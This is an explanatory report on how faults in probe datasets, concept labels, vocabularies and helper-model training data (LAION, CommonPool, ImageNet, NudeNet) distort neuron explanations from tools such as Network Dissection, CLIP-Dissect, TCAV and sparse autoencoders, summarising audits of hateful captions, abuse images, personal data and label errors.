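# How dataset problems reach the interpretability tools built on those datasets

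## What data does an interpretability tool depend on?

Interpretability researchers try to describe what goes on inside an AI model in terms that a person can check. Most of the models they study are neural networks, which are made of layers of small computing units called neurons. When the network processes an image or a text, each neuron produces a number, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. Programmers don't decide what each neuron does. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the network performs well, but leaves no record of what each part does. Interpretability tools are meant to supply that record, with statements such as "this neuron responds to beds" or "this classifier relies on stripes to recognise a zebra". Developers use such statements to find faults and biases, and people who oversee a model may use them to judge whether it is safe.

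An explanation of a neuron is a claim about inputs in general. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes the goal as a readable approximation of the function from inputs to activation, so that a person can tell which inputs activate the neuron strongly and which do not. Nobody can run every possible input through a network, so the tool works from a finite collection of examples that somebody gathered, labelled and described, often for another purpose. Faults in that collection can appear in the explanation.

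### Four places where data enters

The most visible data an interpretability tool depends on is the probe dataset, the images or texts that researchers run through a trained model to explain it. This is usually not the data the model was trained on. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, observe that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by which ones already had suitable labels. Similarity to the model's own training data has mattered little.

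A concept label marks a concept, such as "bed" or "striped", as present in an example. It may apply to a whole image, a single pixel or a single word. People write many of these labels. In other cases, as Oikarinen and colleagues note, another model predicts the labels, or researchers generate inputs from a prompt and use the prompt as the label.

The concept vocabulary is the list of words or phrases a tool can choose as an explanation, so the tool cannot choose one that is missing from the list, however well it fits.

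Finally, an interpretability tool depends on the data used to train it or its helper models. A common helper is CLIP, which learned from captioned images to place pictures and texts in a shared vector space, so that a photograph of a dog lands near the word "dog". Other tools use captioning models, which write descriptions of pictures, or large language models. This data is the least visible, because anyone can run the tool without handling its helpers' training data.

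### Network Dissection, step by step

Network Dissection works by counting pixels, which makes its dependence on data easy to see. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) designed it for image networks in *Network Dissection* and assembled its probe dataset, Broden, from several older collections. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that Broden has 1,197 concepts across scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

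To explain one neuron, the researchers proceed as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Scale the neuron's coarse activation map up to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For every concept, measure how well the active pixels match the labelled ones.
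5. Keep the best-matching concept as the neuron explanation, provided that its score exceeds 0.04.

The score in step 4 is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the set of active pixels in image x, L(x) is the set of pixels that carry the concept's label, and the sums run over the images. The numerator counts pixels that are both active and labelled, and the denominator counts pixels that are active, labelled or both. The score is 1 when the active pixels and the labelled pixels match exactly.

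Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels. "Bed" covers 2,000 pixels and overlaps the active region on 600. The union is 1,000 + 2,000 − 600 = 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 600/2,400 = 0.25. "Pillow" covers 400 pixels and overlaps on 200, which gives a union of 1,200 and an IoU of about 0.17. Both pass the cut-off, and the neuron is named "bed" because that IoU is higher. If "bed" were deleted from the labels, the same neuron would be named "pillow", even though the network and the pictures hadn't changed, and the score wouldn't show that a label was missing.

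A partly missing label can have the same effect. If annotators had missed 60% of the bed pixels, evenly across the pictures, "bed" would cover 800 pixels and overlap on 240. Its IoU would drop to about 0.15, and "pillow" would again score higher.

How common a concept is matters too. The threshold marks roughly 0.5% of all pixels as active, whatever the pictures show. A concept that covers 20% of the pixels therefore cannot score much above 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if every active pixel lies inside it, and that is below the cut-off. A neuron that responds to sky could fail to get that name in a collection of landscapes and get it easily in a collection of kitchens with small windows. (The real procedure counts only images that have some label from the concept's category, which can shift these figures.)

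Bau and colleagues wrote that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set". Their test with human raters gives some idea of how much the data set limits the tool. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, raters accepted 71% of the tool's labels as good descriptions, against 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the tool's labels and 82% of the human ones. According to the researchers, the tool did poorly in the first layer because Broden's colours and textures suited only a minority of the neurons there.

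The pillow example is invented, but *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports a real one. A neuron appeared, on inspection, to respond to shop windows, but the probe dataset, a collection of labelled scenes called ADE20K, has no label for them. The neuron's explanation was "trade name", presumably because shop windows tend to have signs on them, and its IoU was 0.093. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts to the vocabulary, those concepts appeared in the explanation and the IoU rose.

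They could do this cheaply because they had replaced human annotation with a segmentation model, which outlines whatever objects a user names. The explanations then depend on that model's labels. For the neurons' strongest activations, explanations based on the model's labels shared only 56% of their concepts with explanations based on human labels. One neuron's explanation changed from "CD player" to "video player". In other cases the segmentation model had mistaken one object for another, such as a vertical tank for an arcade machine. Yet the average IoU in that range was almost the same, 0.070 with human labels and 0.079 with the model's, so the score did not show which labels were right.

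### Five other tools and what they need

*Concept vectors.* *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, which starts from a concept the user picks. To study "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The user then takes pictures of zebras and computes whether moving each picture's activations slightly along the vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures for which it would.

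TCAV thus needs concept labels (the example pictures) and a probe dataset of zebras. It tests only the concepts the user thinks to ask about. A few examples can be enough, and for one test the researchers took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. To filter out meaningless vectors, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures and keep only concepts with consistent scores. This check cannot catch a skew in the concept pictures, because they stay the same in every run. When the researchers built a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest.

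*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes the need for concept labels. It takes unlabelled probe images and a vocabulary, by default the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every image against every word, and the method assigns each neuron the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations across the images. Because CLIP's scores replace the labels, the explanation also depends on the large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web, that CLIP was trained on. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that the method works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well.

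One test of the method used the output neurons of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. Each output neuron stands for one known class, so the names the method assigns can be checked. With the class names as vocabulary, the method found the exact name for 95% of neurons when the probe images came from ImageNet, 70.5% when they came from Broden, and 46.2% when they came from CIFAR-100, a collection without dogs or birds. The last figure is bad, but Network Dissection would do worse, because it always gives a score of zero to a concept that is absent from its pictures. A larger vocabulary also helped. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the match between assigned and true names rose from 0.42 with 3,000 words to 0.53 with 20,000.

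*Concept bottleneck models* build the explanation into the model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a network first predicts a set of named concepts and then derives its answer from those predictions alone. One of the paper's models predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, from a knee X-ray, then computes the severity of arthritis from those predictions. The set of concepts has to be chosen before training starts, and every training example needs concept labels. The labels for a bird-identification model were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it.

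Newer versions avoid the labelling. Their developers take the vocabulary from a knowledge base, a list of common words or a language model, and use CLIP to score how strongly each concept is present (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*). The scores therefore inherit CLIP's biases. For example, *ConceptScope* (2025) reports that for the class "albatross", a seabird, CLIP slightly favours an ocean background over a forest one. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), such correlations directly affect bottleneck models built on CLIP, where the score for one concept becomes entangled with the scores for others that usually appear with it.

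*Linear probes.* A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect a property, such as the tense of a sentence. It works much like the classifier inside TCAV. The probe learns from labelled examples, called its probe training set, and the labels determine which properties it can detect. This set is different from a probe dataset, which is run through the model being explained. Lee and colleagues report an existing objection to the method: because the probe is trained separately from the model, it may detect something that only correlates with the concept, or something the model does not use.

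*Sparse autoencoders.* A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the quantity that training minimises as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where x is the activation vector, f(x) lists how much of each dictionary entry to use, and x̂ is the vector rebuilt from those entries. The left-hand term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The right-hand term counts the entries in use, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers call the entries latents and can often read one as a single concept. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out, an SAE needs no list of concepts in advance. It does need a great deal of text. For the SAEs that accompany Google's Gemma 3 language models, McDougall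 and colleagues used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own pretraining data, and added chat prompts from two public collections for the chat versions.

Latents come without names, and naming them requires a probe dataset and a helper model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model. For each latent, they collected 40 short excerpts on which it was active and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a description. The descriptions are free text, so their wording depends on what Llama learned in training. In one large SAE, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer never became active on this text, so they could not be described. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

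### Inherited distortion and model bias

An inherited distortion is an error in an explanation that comes from the tool's data rather than from the model. Calling the bed neuron "pillow" is one example. Such errors are easy to confuse with correct explanations that look objectionable because the model itself is objectionable. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant when a widely used image classifier recognised an apron, and that a racial concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball". If the classifiers do depend on sex and race in this way, the explanations are correct, and the tool is meant to reveal that dependence. Earlier research had found the same ping-pong link by other means, which gives that result some support. Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks trained on pictures with captions written into them. They independently checked whether each network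 relied on the picture or the caption by removing the captions, and the TCAV scores agreed closely with the results.

Suppose, though, that the "female" pictures were collected carelessly and many of them showed women in aprons. The concept vector would point partly towards aprons, and the score could be high even for a classifier that doesn't use sex. The reader couldn't tell from the reported result whether the classifier was biased or the example pictures were at fault. Retraining the classifier makes sense in the first case but would be wasted effort in the second.

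*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) makes a similar distinction for feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. If the model were the only source of bias, every attribution method would show the same bias on the same model, so disagreement between methods suggests that the methods themselves add bias. The argument is weaker for faults in data, since two tools that both use CLIP may agree because they share its errors.

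The distinction blurs when a concept bottleneck model trains on wrong labels for "black wings". The model still uses the number with that name to produce its answer, so the explanation identifies the right number but misstates what it means.

Several kinds of problem in a dataset can distort the interpretability tools built on it. If a concept is missing, the tool uses the next-best word, which may name a related concept or be too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on dogs and cats but on no other animal in a set of six pictures. "Pet" has an IoU of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5, so without "pet" in the vocabulary the neuron is labelled a dog detector. Another problem is skewed frequencies, which occur even in carefully built datasets. Bau and colleagues report that Broden has an average of 38 samples for each scene label and 59,250 for each colour.

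Wrong labels can be hard to notice because many of the scores researchers use to grade explanations barely change when labels are wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues randomly deleted half of a concept's labels in one test and added extra labels in another. Only five of 18 scoring methods passed both tests, and IoU was one of them.

Stereotyped associations, such as one between "nurse" and women, can enter through a word list or through the captions that trained a helper model. Harmful content has the least straightforward effects. Audits have found hateful captions and illegal images in some of the collections behind these tools. A slur in a concept vocabulary could in principle become the name of a neuron, but an abusive photograph in a probe dataset may harm the person in it without changing any explanation.

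## What have audits found in the datasets these tools use?

Most auditors of AI datasets have looked for hateful text, illegal images, personal details or wrong labels in collections that train image generators and classifiers. They did not have interpretability in mind, but some of these collections also supply interpretability tools, either because a helper model such as CLIP was trained on them or because researchers use their images as a probe dataset. How much a problem affects a tool's explanations therefore depends on how the tool uses the data, and may not match how often auditors found the problem.

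### LAION's captions

LAION is a non-profit organisation that builds caption datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION (2023) says its datasets contain links to pictures on the public web rather than the pictures themselves. Each link is paired with alt-text, and users download the pictures. LAION-400M, released in 2021, has 414 million pairs. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English captions and form a subset called LAION-2B-en.

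These corpora reach interpretability tools through CLIP. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a private collection of 400 million pairs, which outsiders cannot inspect. LAION set out to build an open substitute, and researchers have used it to train open versions of the model under the name OpenCLIP. A tool that scores pictures against words, as CLIP-Dissect does, can run on either. So an audit of LAION examines the actual training data of some helper models, but for the original CLIP it only indicates what a similar web crawl tends to contain. (The two are not independent, because LAION used the original CLIP to select its data and kept a pair only if CLIP rated the picture and the caption as similar enough.)

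LAION's search page let users type a word and see the pictures that CLIP placed closest to it. In September 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched for ordinary words. "Aunty", "Latina", "Nigerian" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) returned pictures from pornographic websites, and some of the pictures they found depicted rape. The researchers thought the results for words such as "CEO" and "terrorist" centred on Europe and the English-speaking world. They also found racist slurs in the dataset, and harmless pictures with offensive words in their captions.

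A search like this tests CLIP as much as the dataset, because CLIP ranks the results. The researchers therefore counted captions as well. Of 34,516 captions with the word "Desi", a term for people of South Asian origin, 34.1% had a word such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or the link. The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and about 16% for "nun". LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was unsafe, and its automatic flag rated most of the suspect "Desi" pictures as unlikely to be unsafe. But the percentages are rough. "Hot" and "adult" occur in many innocent captions, and if the search matched parts of words, "photo" and "hotel" counted too. The researchers wrote that the task needs something more sophisticated than string matching.

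For interpretability, the search results are more worrying than the counts, because CLIP-Dissect performs nearly the same operation when it scores probe images against a vocabulary. If CLIP associates "Latina" with pornography, CLIP-Dissect could explain a neuron that responds to nudity as "Latina". This is an inference, since Birhane and colleagues did not test neuron explanations.

### Did a larger LAION contain more hate?

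Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en in *Into the LAION's Den* (2023). They took 100,000 captions from each of the two datasets' combined 160 files, 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. A classifier called pysentimiento scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and a caption failed if any score exceeded 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. At the latter rate, about 8 million captions in all of LAION-2B-en would fail.

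Dividing the difference by 0.298 gives an increase of about 15%, yet the paper's figure is 12.26%. The researchers chose a conservative calculation to allow for sampling error. Their 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.292 to 0.304 for LAION-400M and from 0.341 to 0.347 for LAION-2B-en. They took the two ends that lie closest together, the top of the first interval and the bottom of the second:

(0.341 − 0.304) ÷ 0.304 ≈ 12.2%

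(The paper's extra decimals presumably come from unrounded figures.) The increase could be smaller than this only if at least one true rate lay outside its interval.

This allows for sampling error but not for other differences between the datasets. LAION lowered the CLIP similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues name this as a possible cause. They also suspect that the larger crawl drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. There is good evidence that LAION-2B-en has a higher failure rate. The rates for individual files ranged from 0.26% to 0.33% in LAION-400M and from 0.297% to 0.382% in LAION-2B-en, with a clear gap between the averages. But two datasets are too few to support the broader claim that datasets become more hateful as they grow.

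The number of flagged captions that are actually hateful is less certain. One caption that scored 0.902 for hate was a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same comparison, lists a caption that was flagged because it scored 0.517 for aggression. It urges readers to tell a man to burn his trousers. False alarms matter a great deal when the overall rate is this low. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 400 would give a rate of 0.25% for a dataset with no hate in it. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either rate, because the same errors should occur in both, unless the larger dataset has a higher share of captions that the classifier tends to get wrong.

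The classifier may also miss a lot of hateful content, since its developers trained it to detect misogyny and racism rather than every kind of hatred. Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how its accuracy differs across varieties of English. They cite evidence that hate-speech classifiers flag tweets in African-American English as abusive far more often than other tweets.

### Why an image filter misses hateful captions

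A developer who wants to clean LAION before training a CLIP model might rely on LAION's safety score, which a classifier computes from the image alone. The score runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and LAION recommends a cut-off of 0.5. Birhane and colleagues used Pysentimiento to check the captions of images above and below that cut-off. It rated 6.25% of the captions as probably hateful for images classed as unsafe, and 0.24% for images classed as safe.

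The filter removes some hateful text, but the safe side is so much larger that it may still hold most of the hateful captions. LAION (2024) reports that a slightly stricter cut-off of 0.45 removes about 3% of pairs. If the unsafe side is roughly that size, every 100,000 pairs include about 190 hateful captions on the unsafe side (6.25% of 3,000) and about 230 on the safe side (0.24% of 97,000). On this rough estimate, more than half of the captions that pysentimiento rates as hateful pass the filter.

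Among the remaining pairs, the researchers found inoffensive pictures with captions about sexual violence against women. Such pairs are arguably worse for an interpretability tool than pornographic pictures with accurate captions, because they teach CLIP to link ordinary content with abusive words, while an accurate caption teaches it a true association, however unpleasant. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering pictures and text together.

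An earlier version of the comparison also tested models trained on the datasets. Birhane and colleagues had CLIP-type models match each photograph of a face to "human being" or to one of seven offensive classes. Among models of the same size and architecture, those trained on the 2-billion-pair dataset were half as likely to choose "human being" as those trained on the 400-million-pair one. They were also twice as likely to choose "criminal" for Black women's faces and five times as likely for Black men's. CLIP does a similar task inside an interpretability tool, where it picks the best-fitting word from a fixed list. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the result does not show that hateful captions caused the change.

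### Abuse images and the withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, mainly compared digital fingerprints of the linked pictures with databases of known abuse images. Some fingerprints match only exact copies, while others, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also match altered ones. Thiel then used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find more suspected images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child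 Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies validated 1,008.

That is about one validated image in every 5.8 million. Images this rare probably have no noticeable effect on how CLIP scores ordinary words. They matter because of the children in them, whose pictures circulate again with every copy of the dataset, and because a researcher who downloaded the full dataset then possessed illegal images.

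LAION immediately took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline, along with the derived datasets it knew of and could reach, and urged users to delete or clean their copies. It complained that it had heard about the report from the press only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION removed 2,236 links after comparing its data with a list from Thiel and more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. Its staff could do this without opening the suspect links because LAION had already computed fingerprints of its pictures in early 2023.

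LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to suspected abuse images. This holds only for images already known to the organisations that keep lists of image fingerprints, because unreported images aren't on those lists.

Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions. The "research" version leaves out 65 million pairs that combine a very high unsafe score with suspicious keywords in the text. The "research-safe" version leaves out 176 million, using the stricter cut-off of 0.45. As LAION describes them, neither procedure filters specifically for hateful captions, so many of those probably remain.

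For eight months, researchers had no official copy of the data that many open CLIP models were trained on. LAION had promoted its datasets as a way to make research on these models reproducible, since companies such as OpenAI do not disclose their training data. Without the data, someone who got a strange neuron explanation from a tool built on OpenCLIP could not look up the captions that might have caused it. Re-LAION-5B restores much of that ability, but the pairs removed from it could include the ones needed to trace an older model's error.

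Withdrawing the dataset did not affect models already trained on it. ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* that Thiel praised the clean-up but wanted distributors to withdraw the "tainted models" as well. One of them, an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, remained easily accessible until the company Runway removed it in August 2024. An interpretability tool that relied on a LAION-trained helper model would also have kept working while the dataset was withdrawn.

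### Personal data in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, used LAION's method on a larger scale to collect 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its curators built it to help researchers train better CLIP models, so it can reach interpretability tools by the same route as LAION. They say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B.

For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million image-caption pairs, and searched it for personal information. Software flagged suspicious pictures and captions, which the researchers then inspected by eye. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, some of them children's.

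The researchers counted résumés cautiously. A keyword search produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 were still online. They discarded everything illegible or obviously fake, which left 805. They then kept only those that matched a real person's online profile or news coverage on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. From the remaining 168, they estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés.

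CommonPool's curators used a face detector to find and blur faces to protect privacy. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 pictures and checked those where only the second one found a face. In 854 pictures, the curators' detector had missed a real human face. At that rate, the full dataset contains at least 100 million such pictures, although most of the missed faces are very small.

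Personal images in CommonPool can put privacy at risk without distorting an explanation, since a passport photograph with an accurate caption is still accurate data. Many tools illustrate a neuron with the pictures that activate it most. A tool that drew those pictures from CommonPool could put a stranger's face or résumé on a public web page.

The audit's other results are more relevant to explanations. About 113,000 of the 12.8 million pairs mention a celebrity. Most of those mentions are of Americans and Britons, and Donald Trump appears more than twice as often as anyone else. A helper model trained on such captions gets many more examples of American politicians than of most other people. The curators also found that models trained on blurred faces could still classify race and gender significantly better than chance.

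Some of the data is also disappearing. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked, although all of them had worked two years earlier. Hong and colleagues also report that the public search page for LAION has closed, though anyone can still run its code locally. Even without an official withdrawal, an auditor can no longer retrieve all the data a particular CLIP model learned from.

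### Abuse images in NudeNet

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training nudity detectors. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, found nearly 680 pictures in it that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors, according to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The count is a minimum, because the analysts searched only for material they already knew. The dataset had been on Academic Torrents since 2019, and the pictures were no longer available there after the charity sent a removal notice.

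None of the interpretability tools introduced so far uses NudeNet. It could still affect them indirectly, because developers may use a nudity detector to screen a caption corpus or a probe dataset. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 used the pictures and 29 used the trained classifier. Researchers who used the classifier may never have handled the pictures.

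### Wrong labels in ImageNet

People checked ImageNet's labels, unlike LAION's captions, but the check was weak. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that ImageNet's builders collected candidate pictures from the web for each category and paid crowd workers to confirm that the named object was present. The workers did not see alternative labels that might have fitted better. Most research uses a version called ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, more than a million training images and 50,000 validation images.

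Many of the networks that researchers explain were trained on ImageNet. Researchers also use its images as a probe dataset, as Oikarinen and Weng did when they tested CLIP-Dissect.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, devised a way to find label errors without inspecting every picture. A classifier first estimated how likely each picture was to belong to each class. The researchers used these estimates to work out how often pictures of one class carried the label of another, and then selected the pictures whose labels looked least plausible. They selected 5,440 pictures from the ImageNet validation set. Five crowd workers examined each one, and the researchers counted the original label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

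The workers found 2,916 label errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. Most workers agreed on the algorithm's proposed replacement label for only 1,428 of these. In the rest, both labels applied, neither did, or the workers could not agree. The rate is a lower bound because the workers never saw the 44,560 pictures that the algorithm had not flagged. The test images of CIFAR-100, another probe dataset in the CLIP-Dissect experiment, had almost the same error rate, 5.85%.

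Later recounts arrived at higher figures. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a check of 13,450 validation images, mostly of wild animals, in which researchers worked with ecologists and found 12% of the labels wrong. In some classes more than 90% were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had trained annotators relabel the entire validation set and also arrived at about 12%. Their data allow a breakdown:

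| What the annotators found | Images |
|---|---|
| One valid label, different from the original | 2,763 |
| Several valid labels, none of them the original | 1,387 |
| No object from any of the 1,000 classes | 1,886 |
| Total with a wrong original label | 6,036 (12.1%) |

A third of all the images needed more than one label, so even a correct original label was incomplete for them. As the bed and pillow example showed, a missing label can change a neuron's name as easily as a wrong one can.

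The recounts also disagree with one another. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier ones and found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one study. The studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the full validation set. Part of the disagreement is over the rules, such as whether a barely visible car wheel counts. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the 2026 recount. Its seven annotators were all European, were not wildlife experts, and saw suggestions from models such as OpenCLIP that may have influenced their choices. An ImageNet error rate therefore depends on how a study defines an error, although the recounts leave little doubt that thousands of labels are wrong.

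The errors also cluster in particular classes, which matters more for interpretability. ImageNet has a class called "tiger cat", meaning a striped domestic cat, and another called "tiger". When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the "tiger cat" training images, it classified 57.2% as tabby cats, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. The researchers take the 23.8% as an estimate of the share that really are tigers. In the "canoe" class, the training images mainly show canoes, while all the validation images show kayaks.

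A network trained on these labels learns to label some tigers as tiger cats. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce such systematic errors more than smaller ones do. If an interpretability tool then names the network's "tiger cat" output neuron "tiger", it has described part of what the neuron does, but a test that uses the class name as the correct answer will mark it wrong. Oikarinen and Weng graded CLIP-Dissect against class names in this way, so a few of its apparent mistakes could come from errors in ImageNet's labels. Such a test can also mark a tool right for giving a class name that describes the network's behaviour badly.

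The error rate of the training labels is less clear. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the training set, and warn that their revised class definitions may not fit it. They estimate that labels in six test sets derived from ImageNet are wrong 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as ImageNet's own, by counting the pictures on which two strong models agreed with each other but not with the label. This method assumes that the models are as reliable on the derived sets as on ImageNet. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, for example, because its makers picked pictures that classifiers get wrong.

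### ImageNet's "person" categories

The full ImageNet is much larger than the 1,000-class version and takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It had 2,832 categories for people. As Birhane and colleagues relate, ImageNet's own curators later advised removing 2,674 of them, or 94%. Some categories were offensive, and others named something that a picture cannot show. (A photograph doesn't reveal that someone is a debtor, for example.)

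ImageNet-1k has very few classes for people, so tools that use it mostly avoid this problem. The risk is greater for a concept vocabulary, because a developer who copied every noun for a person from WordNet would include slurs, along with words for character traits that no image neuron could detect. The re-annotation of ImageNet by Volkov and colleagues does not help, since they state that they did not address problematic categories.

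Similar criticism led the makers of Tiny Images, a collection of very small pictures, to withdraw it. CIFAR-100, a hand-labelled subset of Tiny Images with 100 ordinary classes, remains in use.

### Text for sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use text from C4 and the Pile to train sparse autoencoders and to show what activates their latents. C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl. The research collective EleutherAI assembled the Pile from web pages, books, academic papers, code and other sources.

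Much of the evidence concerns unfiltered Common Crawl. Birhane and colleagues cite a study that classified between 4.02% and 5.24% of it as hate speech and found at least one hateful word or phrase in 17.78%. Another study found that 155 million of a billion web addresses fell into categories that European data-protection law treats as sensitive, such as health and religion. These rates do not directly apply to C4 or the Pile, whose makers filtered their web text. They are also not comparable with the 0.3% for LAION's captions, because a web page has far more words than a caption and the studies used different methods.

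Filters can introduce problems too. C4's makers discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms, a rule that also removes harmless pages about sex and sexuality. Birhane and colleagues, citing an audit of C4, warn that filters that ignore context can erase marginalised languages, identities and experiences. They describe the Pile as an effort to reduce problematic content through careful curation, but they are describing its makers' aims, not measuring its contents.

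Hateful text isn't necessarily a defect in a dataset used for a sparse autoencoder. A person overseeing a language model may well want to know which latent responds to slurs, and the usual way to find out is to run text with slurs through the model. The drawback is that the people who write the descriptions have to read the text, as does anyone who browses the examples on a public site.

### Datasets that these audits did not cover

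None of the audits above covers Broden or MILANNOTATIONS, two of the datasets most closely tied to interpretability. Broden is the set of labelled pictures that Network Dissection uses. MILANNOTATIONS is a collection of descriptions that people wrote after looking at the image regions that most activate individual neurons, and researchers use it to train models that describe further neurons automatically. Smaller resources have received some attention, including ConceptNet, a knowledge base that supplies concept vocabularies, and the bird-attribute labels used to train concept bottleneck models.

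Broden's makers published counts of how often each type of label occurs, but these don't show how many labels are wrong or missing. ImageNet's error rate can't stand in for Broden's, because an annotator making pixel labels can name the right object and still outline it badly. A useful audit would have people relabel a sample of pictures without seeing the old labels, and would count missing labels separately from wrong ones. It would also report results for each concept, because an average error rate of 5% could hide a concept whose labels are mostly wrong, as happened with some of ImageNet's animals.

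An auditor of MILANNOTATIONS would have to check whether the descriptions fit the pictures and whether annotators described different groups of people in different terms. If annotators wrote "doctor" for men in white coats and "nurse" for women in the same coats, a model trained on the descriptions would probably make the same distinction when describing new neurons.

Outsiders cannot audit closed training data this way. Closed data includes the 400 million image-text pairs used to train OpenAI's CLIP and the training text of Llama, the language model family that Paulo and colleagues used to describe latents. LAION lists Llama among the models whose weights are public but whose makers have not disclosed the data or how they assembled it. Outsiders can still test how such a model behaves, as Birhane and colleagues did with photographs of faces, but if it favours an offensive or mistaken word,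 they cannot look up the training examples responsible.

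## Do word lists taken from captions and knowledge bases carry their stereotypes into explanations?

A concept vocabulary is easier to audit than a caption corpus, because a person can read thousands of words in a day. Developers usually take the vocabulary from web captions, a knowledge base, a language model or a list of common English words, and any of these may contain stereotypes. A stereotype can reach an explanation through a loaded term, or through a harmless term that the helper model wrongly links to certain people.

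### How SpLiCE describes an image

CLIP represents each picture as a vector of several hundred numbers, which nobody can read directly. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that rewrites this vector as a weighted sum of word vectors. For a photograph, the words might be "beach", "surfer" and "sunset".

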